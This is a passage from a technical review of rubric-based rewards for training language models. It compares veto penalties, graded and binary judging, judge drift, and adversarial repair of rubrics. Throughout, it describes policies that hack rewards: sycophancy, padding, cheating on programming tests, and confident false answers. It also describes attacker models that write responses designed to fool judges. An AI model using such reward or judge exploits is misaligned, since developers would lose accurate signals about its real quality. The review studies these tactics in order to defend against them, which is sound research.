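*CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) made such a comparison. CARE checks for reward hacking during training by comparing the policy's highest-scoring response to a prompt with a reference answer from GPT-4.1. If a judge finds reward hacking, it rewrites the exploited item or adds an anti-hacking item to that prompt's rubric. In one case, a user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, but the rubric required only "a script", so the policy earned credit for Python code. The new item required a broadcast script and ruled out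 a programming script.

The reward is the share of all items satisfied, multiplied by the verdict on each of the $m$ anti-hacking items:

$$R_{\text{veto}}=R\times s_1\times s_2\times\dots\times s_m$$

Each $s_j$ is 1 if the response complies and 0 if not, so one violation makes the product zero. The anti-hacking items also count towards $R$, so a response that satisfies none of eight ordinary items but avoids two listed tricks still scores 2/10.

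To test the veto, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with anti-hacking items added by the same method, but averaged those items with the others. The table omits CARE's other component, which adds items for general quality. Arena-Hard tests answers to difficult user requests, while InfoBench and FollowBench test instruction following.

| Reward in training | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, adjusted for style | InfoBench | FollowBench, all constraints met |
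|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rubric | 2.0 | 1.9 | 81.2 | 62.8 |
| Anti-hacking items, averaged | 3.4 | 5.1 | 80.8 | 63.4 |
| Anti-hacking items, veto | 5.3 | 9.3 | 82.9 | 64.4 |

The veto scored higher than averaging on every test. Li and colleagues explain that under averaging, the policy can make up for a violation by satisfying other items. But their averaged version is a weak baseline, because if every item counts equally, as in their basic reward formula, violating one item in a list of ten removes only a tenth of the score. The experiment shows that a veto beats a small deduction, but a deduction large enough to cancel the gain from a violation might have done as well.

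The training curves suggest that the anti-hacking items helped even without the veto. With the original rubric, the policy's win rate against the GPT-4.1 answers peaked near step 100 and then fell. With the anti-hacking items, it stayed fairly stable under both averaging and the veto, and was higher with the veto. Win rate measures answer quality, and the researchers didn't report how much undeserved credit the policy earned under each version.

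### Canceling only the suspect credit

Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) use a narrower veto in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*. They train image generators with three scores: one from a preference model trained on about 5 million human votes, one for including what the prompt requested, and one for omitting what it ruled out. The generator had learned to add garbled text to images and to drift towards photorealism when the user wanted another style, both of which the preference model rewarded.

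Detectors now look for these tricks, and a detection affects only the preference score. The researchers standardize that score so that zero is average. If $z$ is the standardized score and $v$ is 1 when a detector fires and 0 otherwise, the new score is

$$\bar z=z-v\,\max(z,0)$$

The formula lowers the preference score of an image with garbled text from 1.5 to 0, but leaves a score of −0.8 unchanged. Multiplying by zero, as CARE does, would raise the −0.8 to 0 and so reward the violation. The formula removes a flagged image's positive score but adds no further penalty, so a flagged image can still rank above a clean one with a negative preference score.

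Ban and colleagues designed the veto to give no reward for avoiding violations, because they worried that the policy would otherwise optimize for satisfying the detectors. They compared it with a version that added the detectors' verdicts to the reward as a separate score. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which judges preferred the trained FLUX.2-dev model's images to the original model's, for two preference models: the public PickScore and one the researchers trained on votes from the Arena leaderboard.

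| Use of the detectors | Arena model: Gemini judge | Arena model: GPT-5.4 judge | PickScore: Gemini judge | PickScore: GPT-5.4 judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2 | 56.1 | 58.1 | 61.1 |
| Added as a separate score | 52.6 | 47.3 | 41.9 | 41.1 |
| Veto on preference score | 63.5 | 56.7 | 57.1 | 58.5 |
| The same veto, applied to every prompt | 55.9 | 50.0 | 57.0 | 55.2 |

The veto did far better than the separate score, but no better overall than training without detectors. It did change what the model was good at, with clean text accounting for 9% of its wins, up from 3%. Win rates don't measure how often the two tricks still occurred. Each figure also comes from the best of five checkpoints in a single run, and choosing the best checkpoint would hide a decline late in training.

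When training compares responses within a group, a clean image gains an advantage whenever other images lose points, even if avoidance itself earns no reward. A separate score and a veto differ in which images the detectors affect. A separate score favors clean images over flagged ones even when the preference model scores both low, so a dull image with no text can benefit. The veto affects only flagged images that would otherwise have earned a high preference score.

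A detector can penalize something the user wanted. Photorealism, for example, is a fault in a cartoon but not in a portrait meant to look like a photograph. A language model therefore decides in advance which detectors apply to each prompt. Without this check (last row of the table), the win rate fell by 7.6 points under the Gemini judge with the Arena preference model, but hardly changed with PickScore.

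A text rubric could limit its vetoes in a similar way. If a response claims to have covered all the standard advice, the veto could cancel the credit for C to G but leave the 5 points for the referral. Each failure clause in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also voids only one group of items.

### What false alarms cost

Every veto item gives the judge another chance to void a good answer by mistake. If each of $m$ veto items misfires on a good response with probability $e$, independently of the others, the response keeps its reward with probability

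$$P(\text{survives})=(1-e)^m$$

| Chance of a misfire per item | 1 veto item | 5 veto items | 10 veto items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 5% | 95% | 77% | 60% |
| 10% | 90% | 59% | 35% |

Deductions are much less sensitive to such mistakes. If ten penalty items each subtract 1 point and each is wrongly marked as violated 5% of the time, a perfect 12-point response loses half a point on average, or 4% of its score. If any violation voids the reward instead, the response loses 40% of its score on average.

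GRPO can make false vetoes more harmful. In a group of eight equally good responses, a single false veto gives the vetoed response an advantage of −2.65 and each of the others +0.38, so the policy learns to avoid a good answer. With five veto items that each misfire 5% of the time, at least one of the eight responses loses its reward in 87% of groups.

Systematic misfires are worse than random ones because they repeatedly penalize the same kind of response, which teaches the policy to avoid something useful. For example, a careless judge might flag "Never give a baby aspirin" because the sentence mentions giving aspirin. A deduction would subtract 4 points, but a veto would void the whole reward for the best answer to the parent's question, and the policy would learn not to warn about aspirin at all. Before using a veto, a designer should test it on responses that mention the bad behaviour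 in order to advise against it.

The penalty item can also be wrong. Li and colleagues warn that a veto amplifies a badly specified constraint, and they had Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 review CARE's decisions about hacking. Both models agreed with 95.2% of the decisions, and both rejected 4.3%. When CARE had no reference answer, both agreed with only 65.3% and both rejected 17.6%. A wrong decision can keep voiding the reward for good responses whenever the same prompt comes up. CARE limits this problem partly by training briefly, since 300 steps cover each of the 9,000 prompts only about three times. If each detection adds one item, few prompts collect more than two.

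Requiring a second judge to confirm each violation would reduce false alarms. If two judges each wrongly flag a violation 5% of the time, independently, they both do so only 0.25% of the time, and a good response passes ten veto items 98% of the time. The drawback is that if each judge detects 90% of real violations, together they confirm only 81%. The second judge only has to check responses that the first one flags, so it adds little computation when violations are rare. Asking the same model twice would help little, because judges tend to repeat their mistakes.

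Duplicate penalty items do less harm under a veto than under deductions, because a response can't lose more than its whole reward. But each duplicate gives the judge another chance to flag a violation by mistake.

### A veto of adjustable strength

A veto doesn't have to be all or nothing. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, multiply the reward by a measure of how genuine the response seems:

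$$R_{\text{gated}}=R\times A^{\gamma}$$

$A$ is an estimated probability that the response earned its reward honestly, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the veto. With $\gamma=2$, a response with $A=0.9$ keeps 81% of its reward and one with $A=0.2$ keeps 4%. With $\gamma=6$, the response with $A=0.2$ keeps almost nothing, but the one with $A=0.9$ also drops to 53%. The formula works only when rewards aren't negative, since shrinking a negative reward would help the response.

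The method adjusts a learned reward model, not a rubric score. A small network called the auditor estimates $A$ from the reward model's internal activations. It learns to recognize exploits by training against a second policy, the hacker, which is trained to earn high rewards without being detected. The researchers then freeze the auditor and use it to train the actual policy.

They tested this on three kinds of exploitation: agreeing with users who are wrong (sycophancy), writing needlessly long answers, and cheating on programming tests. The best veto strength was $\gamma=2$ for sycophancy and length and $\gamma=3$ for cheating on tests. At these settings, genuine responses with high rewards kept 79% to 82% of their reward on average, and exploits kept 5% to 7%. At higher strengths, exploitation continued to fall, but the veto also began to suppress good behaviour.

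Unlike most studies of vetoes, this one measured exploitation directly. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Training | Sycophancy rate (%) | Helpfulness score | Cheating on tests (%) | Programming problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1 | 44.8 | 3.8 | 31.6 |
| Ordinary reward | 67.6 | 79.2 | 56.9 | 37.1 |
| Reward model retrained on the hacker's exploits | 43.1 | 70.4 | 32.3 | 36.8 |
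| Adjustable veto | 36.4 | 78.6 | 18.4 | 38.4 |

The adjustable veto removed most of the exploitation that ordinary training had added, with almost no loss of helpfulness or programming performance. It also beat a reward model that the researchers had retrained on the hacker's exploits, which suggests the gain didn't come only from having examples of exploits. Beigi and colleagues didn't compare the veto with a subtraction of similar strength.

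Even at the best settings, the veto changed how genuine responses ranked against each other, with a rank correlation of only 0.58 to 0.75 between their original and adjusted rewards. That is tolerable if the main danger is exploitation, but it blurs the finer distinctions a rubric is meant to make. The auditor also needs access to the reward model's activations, so a developer couldn't use it with a judge available only through an API.

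### Which violations suit a veto

A veto works best for violations that are rare in the policy's responses. If 90% of responses contain the violation, then in 43% of groups of eight, every response loses its reward and the policy learns nothing. With a deduction, it could still learn from the other rubric items. When a violation is common, a designer could begin with a deduction and switch to a veto once most responses avoid it.

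The violation should also be clear enough that the judge rarely gets it wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* sets the reward to zero when a response gets stuck repeating itself or mixes languages, both of which are visible in the text. Voiding the reward works poorly for false claims when the judge doesn't know the facts. Such a judge might void the reward for 25% of accurate answers while catching only 40% of false ones.

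A veto is worth the remaining risk when the violation is severe. Recommending aspirin for a baby makes an otherwise complete answer unsafe, so good advice elsewhere should not make up for it. A veto also suits a trick that misleads the judge on many items, even if it would do a reader little harm, because a fixed deduction may be smaller than the points the trick gains.

Deductions suit faults that vary in degree, such as wordiness, a cold tone or needless repetition. A veto on wordiness would need a cutoff, and a response one sentence over it could lose the whole reward. With a deduction, that response loses a few points and can still outscore a shorter one that leaves out the referral.

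## Should each judgment be binary or graded?

Every binary judgment needs a cutoff. If a response in the fever example asks for the baby's temperature but not for other symptoms, an accurate binary judge gives it 0 of the 2 points for item B, the same as a response that asks no questions. A graded judgment can give it 1 point.

That point can make a group useful for training. Suppose eight responses all contain the referral (item A), four of them also ask for the temperature, and none contains anything else from the rubric. With binary judgments, all eight score 5/12 and the policy learns nothing from them. With half credit, the four that ask for the temperature score 6/12 and the others still score 5/12. The advantages are then +1 and −1, and the policy learns to ask for the temperature.

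The drawback is that half credit rewards unfinished work. It strengthens the incentive to finish only if the binary judge would have passed more than half of the half-finished answers, and the same is true of splitting the item.

Half credit is riskier on an essential item. If a response tells the parent to see a doctor only if the fever lasts, a judge might award half of item A's 5 points. If that response also earns full credit for B and all the minor advice, it scores 9.5/12, while a short response with only a clear referral and B scores 7/12. A strict binary judge would give both responses 7/12, and a lenient one would give the response with the weak referral 12/12. Half credit therefore reduces the weak referral's advantage when the judge would have been lenient, but creates an advantage when the judge would have been strict.

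*Rubric-Grounded RL* points out that a rubric of binary items already gives partial credit for the response as a whole. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) argues that a GRPO reward should preserve partial credit, but its judge gives a binary verdict on each item. The seven positive items in the fever rubric can produce 13 scores without half credit. Three equally weighted items can produce only four scores with binary judgments and seven with three grades per item, so grading matters most in short rubrics.

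### How well judges agree on grades

Binary judgments are easier to define and to check for agreement between graders. The most direct comparison comes from *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for AI systems that search the web and write long reports. Human annotators and three judge models marked each item as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied, and the researchers then merged the two lower grades to get binary verdicts. Agreement between the models and the annotators, measured by macro-F1 (maximum 1), was 0.72 to 0.76 with two grades and 0.53 to 0.57 with three. Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell responses apart.

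The gap overstates how much a middle grade worsens the judge's performance. If all grades were equally common, random guessing would score about 0.50 with two grades and 0.33 with three, so some of the decline comes from the measure itself. Merging the partial and failing grades also hides disagreements about whether a response partly met an item or missed it, without making the judge better at recognizing a full pass. Half credit raised the scores of the three systems tested by 0.06 to 0.08 and did not change their ranking.

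Chen and colleagues cite work by Mallinar and colleagues in which raters agreed more after the researchers replaced broad Likert ratings (ordered scales such as 1 to 5) with many binary items. But the new items were also narrower, which could explain the higher agreement.

Counting only exact matches can make graded judgments look worse than they are. In *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), Gemini 3 Flash graded 100 chatbot conversations on six items. On the only binary item, factual accuracy, it was right 87% of the time. On four items with ordered grades, it gave the exact grade 38% to 58% of the time but came within one step 85% to 93% of the time.

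A one-step mistake on a graded item changes the reward less than a wrong binary verdict. Suppose a judge using five levels is exactly right on half of the responses, one step off on 40% and two steps off on 10%. Its average error is 15% of the item's weight, compared with 13% for a binary judge that is right 87% of the time. Rao and Callison-Burch warn against ranking the formats from their data, because their only binary item also asked about something different. On the graded items, their judge favored grades near the ends of the scale, so its mistakes were not all harmless noise.

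Scales with more than five points seem to help little. *PersistBench* (2026), a test of how models use stored memories about a user, compared scales with 5 to 10 points on 30 samples. Its three judges agreed most on the 5-point scale, but even there exact agreement was only 40%.

### A grade for one item or a score for everything

Much of the research on grading scales concerns a single score for a whole response. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, collected such scores from six models and 12 people on three scales. Agreement between the models' average and the human average was 0.85 on the scale of 0 to 5, 0.81 on 0 to 10 and 0.84 on 0 to 100, out of a maximum of 1. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so the experiment varied the range of numbers but not how finely raters could grade. It also had no binary condition.

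A whole-response score leaves the judge much more to decide than a graded item does. To rate the fever response from 1 to 5, the judge has to decide whether a missing referral lowers the score by one level or four. With a graded item B, the judge only decides how much of B the response contains, and half credit changes the total by 1/12.

*Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025) compares training on a Likert score with training on a rubric of binary items, and describes the Likert reward as noisy and the binary verdicts as reliable. Gunjal and colleagues also got worse results from a rating without a rubric than from their rubric rewards. Neither result is evidence against graded items, because both experiments compared a rubric with a single overall score.

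### What binary verdicts can hide

The strongest theoretical case for a middle grade is that a developer who looks only at pass or fail verdicts would miss some changes in a policy. Cole (2026) examines which changes in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, assuming that the judge has a hidden score for each item and reports only whether that score is above a fixed cutoff.

If the cutoff is $\tau$, a stretch by a factor $d$ moves each hidden score $s$ to

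$$s'=\tau+d\,(s-\tau)$$

Multiplying each score's distance from a cutoff of 0.7 by 1.5 changes 0.9 to 1.0 and 0.5 to 0.4. The first score still passes and the second still fails, so no binary verdict changes. If a second cutoff at 0.45 separates half credit from no credit, the failing response drops from half credit to none.

Cole's main theorem shows when a second cutoff is enough. It assumes that the hidden scores follow a joint Gaussian (normal) distribution both before and after the change, that no item's score is fully determined by the others, and that the cutoffs stay fixed. If every item is binary, the verdicts have the same joint distribution before and after exactly when

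$$\mu'-\tau=D(\mu-\tau),\qquad \Sigma'=D\,\Sigma\,D$$

Here $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the means and covariances of the hidden scores before the change, and $\mu'$ and $\Sigma'$ are those after it. Now $\tau$ contains one cutoff per item, and $D$ is a diagonal matrix with one positive stretch factor per item. For any item with three or more grades, the factor must be 1, so any stretch is detectable.

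For one item, a single cutoff shows only the pass rate, and many combinations of mean and standard deviation give the same pass rate. In the table, half credit starts at 0.45 and full credit at 0.7.

| Hidden scores | Mean | Standard deviation | No credit | Half credit | Full credit | Average reward with half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.20 | 23% | 46% | 31% | 0.54 |
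| Stretched by 1.5 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 37% | 32% | 31% | 0.47 |
| Squeezed by half | 0.65 | 0.10 | 2% | 67% | 31% | 0.64 |

A binary judge would report a 31% pass rate in all three cases. Under the Gaussian assumption, adding a fourth or fifth grade doesn't rule out any more stretches. Without that assumption, more grades fix more points on the scale, but they don't reveal changes within a grade, such as a rise from 0.9 to 0.95 here.

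### Cole's tests and their limits

Cole tested the theorem on grades from real training runs. The policy, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, answered mathematics problems from MATH-500 and science problems from SciBench. Qwen3.5-27B graded each response on seven items as 0, 0.5 or 1. Cole fitted the Gaussian model to 8,192 early responses from each dataset, then stretched one item at a time by a factor of 1.5, which gave 14 tests.

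All 14 stretches changed the distribution of the three grades but not the distribution of binary verdicts. With 1,024 responses and a 5% false-alarm rate, a statistical test would detect each change in the grades at least 96.5% of the time. These detection rates are upper limits, because the test uses the exact distributions, which a developer would have to estimate. The stretches were also artificial changes to the fitted model rather than behavior the policy had learned.

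No grading scale, even a continuous one, can separate a real improvement from a change that raises each item's hidden score in proportion to how strongly that item depends on overall quality. Suppose a more confident tone adds 0.2 to the hidden score on one item and 0.1 on another. If a real improvement would raise them in the same ratio, the grades can't show which happened. Cole constructed a pair of such cases for the MATH items. The rewards and the probabilities of all 2,187 combinations of grades were identical, but the predicted accuracy of the answers differed by 18 percentage points. Only outside evidence, such as known answers or an independent judge, could distinguish the two cases.

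This part of the analysis also assumes that ordinary improvement raises one quality shared by all the items. The assumption roughly fit the training runs on MATH and SciBench, but on HealthBench it predicted the changes in the grades less accurately than assuming no change. Cole suggests that medical tasks vary too much for a single shared quality. HealthBench is the closest of the three datasets to the fever example, so this part of the analysis may not apply to medical rubrics.

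Cole also looked for a natural case in which answers got worse while the verdicts exactly matched an ordinary improvement. Such cases can be constructed, but Cole found none. Ten training runs that deliberately rewarded presentation over soundness all produced verdicts that ordinary improvement could not explain. Four searches through existing responses found no exact match either. One search raised the reward by 3.1 points and lowered accuracy by 4.4, short of the 5-point loss Cole required. Another selected responses for presentation, but accuracy rose by 5.7 points.

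These results concern what a developer can detect from the verdicts. They do not show that policies hack graded rewards less, because Cole did not compare training on binary verdicts with training on three grades.

Graded rewards could even increase the incentive for some hacking. A policy trained on binary verdicts gains nothing from the squeeze in the table, because no verdict changes. With half credit, the same squeeze raises the average reward from 0.54 to 0.64 without producing any more full passes, so the middle grade that makes the change visible also rewards it.

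A developer could avoid this by having the judge record three grades but rewarding only full credit. The records would then show any growth in the share of partial answers. The policy would still learn nothing about an item that no response in the group fully satisfied.

### Finer scores in training

Few training experiments offer evidence on whether judgments should be binary or graded. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, ProRubric did about as well with graded judgments as with binary ones, but each judgment covered a group of items rather than a single item.

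*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that write a yes-or-no verdict on each rubric item with probes, which estimate the probability that the response meets the item. A probe uses a small classifier, trained on GPT-4o's verdicts, that takes a language model's internal activations as input.

The probability that a response satisfies an item is different from a grade for how much of the item it satisfies. If a response clearly asks only for the temperature, the probability that it satisfies item B should be close to zero, but a graded judgment would give it half credit. Despite this difference, the experiment shows what can happen when a policy trains on finer scores.

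Xie and colleagues used each judge to train the same 4-billion-parameter policy on science questions, and GPT-4o scored the results. The untrained policy scored 0.232.

| Training judge | Agreement with GPT-4o on fixed responses (macro-F1) | Trained policy's score from GPT-4o | Average training reward at step 800 | Groups with every reward above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written verdicts, 8B model | 0.609 | 0.594 | 0.706 | 12.5% |
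| Probe, 1.7B model | 0.835 | 0.643 | 0.911 | 12.5% |
| Probe, 8B model | 0.864 | 0.506 | 1.000 | 100% |

The small probe produced the best policy and needed about a tenth of the judging time. Its lead over the written verdicts is uncertain, though, because the 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.57 to 0.71 and 0.52 to 0.66). The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of finer scores, since only the probes were trained on GPT-4o's verdicts.

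The 8B probe agreed best with GPT-4o on fixed responses but produced the worst of the trained policies. By step 800, its rewards had saturated, and their standard deviation within a group averaged only 0.0005. GRPO divides by this standard deviation, so it turns tiny differences into full-sized advantages even if they are meaningless. With written verdicts, the standard deviation was 0.102, so a sum of binary verdicts can separate responses better than a continuous score, though these figures come from only eight groups per judge.

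The training reward exceeded GPT-4o's score by 0.11 with the written verdicts, 0.27 with the small probe and 0.49 with the large one. These gaps are only a rough sign of undeserved credit because the two scores come from different prompts. They are not evidence that finer scores resist exploitation better.

### Judge size and drifting boundaries

A middle grade helps only if the judge uses it for partial answers, and small judges often overlook what is missing. When Qwen3-1.7B wrote verdicts on science answers, 33.7% of all verdicts were wrong passes and 4.2% were wrong failures. For example, one item required an explanation that fusion in stars releases energy by converting mass, but the judge passed an answer that said only that hydrogen fuses into helium. A judge that doesn't notice a missing explanation will probably give full marks on any scale.

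Let $u$ be the chance that a judge with three grades gives a half answer full credit, and $v$ the chance that it gives no credit. On an item worth $w$ points, the half answer then earns on average

$$uw+(1-u-v)\,\frac{w}{2}=\frac{w}{2}\,(1+u-v)$$

With $u=0.3$ and $v=0.1$, this is $0.6w$, the same average reward a binary judge would give if it passed 60% of half answers. The middle grade would not strengthen the incentive to finish, but it would cut the reward's standard deviation from $0.49w$ to $0.30w$. A designer can estimate both rates with the deletion test for compound items.

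Weak judges may also struggle with scales in general. In a separate test across all six of Rao and Callison-Burch's items, Gemini 3 Flash matched the reference grade 60% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B matched it 19% of the time, which is about what would be expected by chance.

In Li and colleagues' experiment, Mistral 7B gave consistent scores across the three scales when rating how similar two sentences were (0.94), but much less consistent scores when rating open-ended chat answers (0.48). Llama 3.3 70B reached 0.87 on the chat answers. Model size doesn't fully explain the difference, since the far larger DeepSeek-V3.2 reached only 0.68 on the same task.

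Even a strong judge has to keep its cutoffs steady. Cole's theorem assumes fixed cutoffs, but the fitted cutoffs moved during training by up to 0.24 on MATH and 0.20 on SciBench, after allowing for ordinary improvement. Sampling noise would explain only about 0.03 to 0.04. In the stretched example, if the lower cutoff fell from 0.45 to 0.325, the shares of the three grades would return to their original values and hide the stretch again. A binary cutoff can drift too, and each response that crosses it gains or loses the item's full weight instead of half.

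Shan and Shao propose measuring drift by regrading a fixed set of responses throughout training and calculating one minus the correlation between the new and original scores. This could miss a judge that becomes more lenient towards every response, because the ranking might barely change. Tracking how often the judge gives each grade would help. If the judge model stays the same, regrading old responses also can't reveal that it grades the policy's new responses differently. A reference judge has to grade the new responses as well to detect that.

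Clear boundaries in the rubric's text may reduce these problems. When Sharma and colleagues added short examples to their items, agreement with people rose by 0.03 to 0.04 with three grades and by 0.01 to 0.03 with two. But longer wording is not necessarily clearer, and agreement with three grades fell from about 0.56 to about 0.39 when a language model expanded the items.

Rao and Callison-Burch recommend binary judgments where a threshold is defensible and graded ones where the degrees are meaningful. In the fever rubric, the referral suits a binary judgment because advice to wait should earn nothing. How clearly the response explains the danger is a matter of degree, so it suits a graded judgment with an example for each grade. Splitting Item B into two yes-or-no questions gives the same half credit as the middle grade it seems to need.

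## How can a rubric's remaining weak points be found and covered?

A policy can still exploit a rubric with sensible items, weights and penalties. Rereading the items may not reveal how, because a clearly worded item can reward the wrong answer. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the question demands a single percentage for the chance that ivermectin prevents COVID-19. The supplied evidence contains no prevention trials, so an honest answer has to explain that it can't provide such a number. Claude Sonnet wrote a seven-item rubric for the question, and one item gives 20 of the 100 points for answering "0.0%". A response that confidently stated 0.0% scored 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

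Qin and colleagues had eleven models write rubrics for 150 questions of this kind. For each rubric, an attacker model wrote an answer meant to score well, and another model checked that answer against reference notes on which claims the evidence allows. Between 8% and 26% of each model's rubrics failed, meaning they gave a dishonest answer at least as many points as the honest one. On 45 questions chosen because earlier rubrics had failed on them, the failure rate was 36% to 98%. Rubrics based on the reference notes never failed on those 45, so failure on these questions is avoidable. Telling three of the models to reward faithful use of the evidence helped, but 22% to 49% of their rubrics still failed.

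### Are well-formed rubrics harder to exploit?

In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) measured structure and exploitability separately. They studied general rubrics, whose items apply to many prompts, and used a judge that scored each item from 0 to 10.

For the structural audit, three models vote on whether each item has a single requirement, contains no contradictory rules, can be checked from the prompt and response, is concrete enough to apply, and has a clear scope. The structure score is the average number of these five properties per item. The "0.0%" item would probably have all five, since none of them concerns whether its requirement is the right one.

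The reliability test measures how much scores change when they shouldn't. It compares scores from different judge models, repeated runs of one judge, and reworded versions of the same item.

In the attack test, a model writes 500 responses for each item, trying to score highly while violating the item's purpose. A judge scores them. A separate verifier, which doesn't see the scores, then decides whether each high-scoring response earned its score. The result is the verified fool rate:

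$$\text{fool rate}=\frac{\text{responses that score 7 or more without earning it}}{\text{all attack responses}}$$

Roy and colleagues applied these tests to rubrics from their own method and five earlier methods, using four datasets of human preferences. The table gives agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which has a maximum of 1.

| Method that wrote the rubric | Structure score (out of 5) | Agreement between judges | Fool rate (%) |
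|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRule | 2.12 | 0.513 | 50.2 |
| AgentEval | 3.38 | 0.582 | 33.0 |
| Inverse CAI | 3.44 | 0.558 | 51.7 |
| Auto-Rubric | 3.94 | 0.319 | 29.7 |
| PReMISE | 4.21 | 0.531 | 46.4 |
| CritiQ | 4.40 | 0.358 | 43.9 |

Better structure scores did not reliably go with lower fool rates. The correlation across the six methods is −0.31, but it becomes +0.11 without AutoRule, and six methods are too few for either figure to mean much. A single-item CritiQ rubric had a perfect structure score but a fool rate of 54%, while an AgentEval rubric for the same dataset scored 3 out of 5 on structure and had a fool rate of 30%.

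Agreement between judges was no better a guide to the fool rate, since judges can agree and all be fooled by the same response. Auto-Rubric had the lowest agreement and the lowest fool rate, while Inverse CAI had the second-highest agreement and the highest fool rate.

Roy and colleagues suggest that concrete items are easier to exploit because they give the attacker a precise target. For example, an attacker can learn more about what the response should look like from an item that requires claims to rest on evidence than from one that requires only helpfulness.

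Vague rubrics may have low fool rates without being any safer, because the verifier is less likely to call a response a violation when an item's requirements are unclear. Auto-Rubric's rate may also be low because its items are so narrow that only about 3% of them applied to a typical prompt in the dataset where the researchers measured this.

The verifier also makes mistakes. Three people labelled 42 high-scoring responses and found that 6 of the 22 the verifier had flagged were genuine, while it had missed 3 of the 19 they considered exploits. The choice of verifier can matter even more. Qin and colleagues kept the attacks and judge scores for 45 rubrics fixed and changed only the verifier, the model that decides whether an answer is dishonest. The exploitation rate was 33% with Claude Opus 5, 67% with Gemini-3.8-flash and 76% with GPT-5.6-sol. A fool rate is therefore useful for comparing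 rubrics under one set of models, but not for estimating how often a policy would succeed in exploiting them.

### Repairing the items

Roy and colleagues also used the successful attacks to repair their rubrics. A model reads an item along with responses that the judge scored wrongly, then rewrites the item using a fixed set of seven repairs. The new version replaces the old one only if it lowers the fool rate on held-out examples. A stricter setting also requires the scores to stay as reliable as before.

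| Version of the PReMISE rubrics | Structure score | Agreement between judges | Fool rate (%) | Accuracy on human preferences (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.21 | 0.531 | 46.4 | 65.0 |
| Items reselected to match preferences | 3.83 | 0.499 | 43.2 | 68.6 |
| Repaired, reliability protected | 4.39 | 0.519 | 36.0 | 64.9 |
| Repaired for fool rate only | 4.45 | 0.488 | 29.9 | 64.8 |

The repairs cut the fool rate by up to a third while the structure score rose only slightly. Reselecting the items lowered both the structure score and the fool rate, further evidence that the two can change independently.

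Accuracy on human preferences hardly changed after the repairs. It was measured on ordinary pairs of responses, which nobody wrote to exploit the rubric, so a designer who tested only on such pairs would have concluded that the repairs did nothing.

Several of the seven repairs correspond to structural choices:

| Repair | Example | Closest structural choice |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | Split "helpful, accurate, and safe" into three items | Atomic items |
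| Do-not-reward clause | Give no credit for headings that add no content | A penalty that cancels credit within one item |
| Maximum score | Allow at most 2 of 5 points if any claim is false | A partial veto |
| Non-compensation rule | Cap the total at 2 unless correctness scores at least 3 | A soft gate |
| Applicability condition | Score 0 if the prompt doesn't ask for code | None, since it depends on the prompt |
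| Observable wording | Replace "good reasoning" with stated assumptions and steps | None, since it changes the wording |
| Warning about a known trick | Don't count a list of technical terms as expertise | None, since it changes the wording |

The fool rates are for rubrics with many repairs, so we can't tell from them whether splitting an item helped more than capping its score. The repair process also uses fool rates from the attack test to choose among rewrites, so a different attacker might find the repaired rubrics easier to exploit. Roy and colleagues didn't train a policy on any version of the rubrics.

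### Attacking a rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to rubrics for individual prompts and then uses those rubrics in training. The method, RubricArmor, starts with a rubric that a model wrote from the prompt alone. An attacker writes a response meant to satisfy every item but fail the task, and describes what is wrong with it. The attack succeeds only if a judge gives the response full marks and a quality judge, which never sees the rubric, confirms that the flaw is real and serious.

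A repair model then revises the rubric. RubricArmor accepts the revision if the bad response no longer gets full marks and a reviewer agrees that the change is justified. The attacker tries again after each round. The process runs for up to seven rounds but stops early after three rounds without an accepted revision.

In one example, the task is to name the capital of France. The original rubric checks only the name of the city, so it misses the error in a response that says Paris but places it in Asia. The repair adds an item for the missing fact. Other repairs clarify a vague item or correct one that has the wrong requirement. A new item can also give credit for avoiding an error, which makes it a form of penalty item. The repair model has to keep items atomic, free of overlap and complete enough to judge without outside knowledge.

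This search is more open-ended than the editing test in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, which tried a few edits chosen in advance. It also looks for flaws before training, whereas Dynalize can write a penalty only after the policy has shown the behavior. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* uses a similar search for attacks, but does so to test its judge.

RubricArmor doesn't change how the verdicts are combined into a reward. All items have equal weight, and there are no gates or vetoes. A revision passes the scoring test if the bad response fails just one item, so in a rubric with five items that response could still earn 80%. If the fever rubric had equal weights and a repair added an item against false claims, a response with invented facts about infant immunity would drop from full marks to 8/9. That drop is enough to discourage the invention as long as it doesn't earn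 points on other items.

The repaired rubrics picked the preferred response in a pair with an average accuracy of 77.1% across nine test sets, compared with 70.1% for the original rubrics and 74.0% for the best competing method. On JudgeBench, the average rubric grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 items, so longer lists can't explain much of the gain.

Two variants show that the attacker has to write an actual bad response. Accuracy was 71.7% when it only described possible flaws, and 72.8% when it wrote a response that satisfied the rubric but didn't try to make it bad. Asking a model to criticize its own rubric seems to help little, much like the general instruction that Qin and colleagues tried.

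Yang and colleagues trained three small policies using rubrics for 2,000 real chatbot prompts. Training with RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 combinations of policy and test score. The results for Qwen2.5-7B are the most informative about padding. AlpacaEval 2.0 has a judge compare the policy's answers with those of a reference model, and also reports a win rate adjusted for length.

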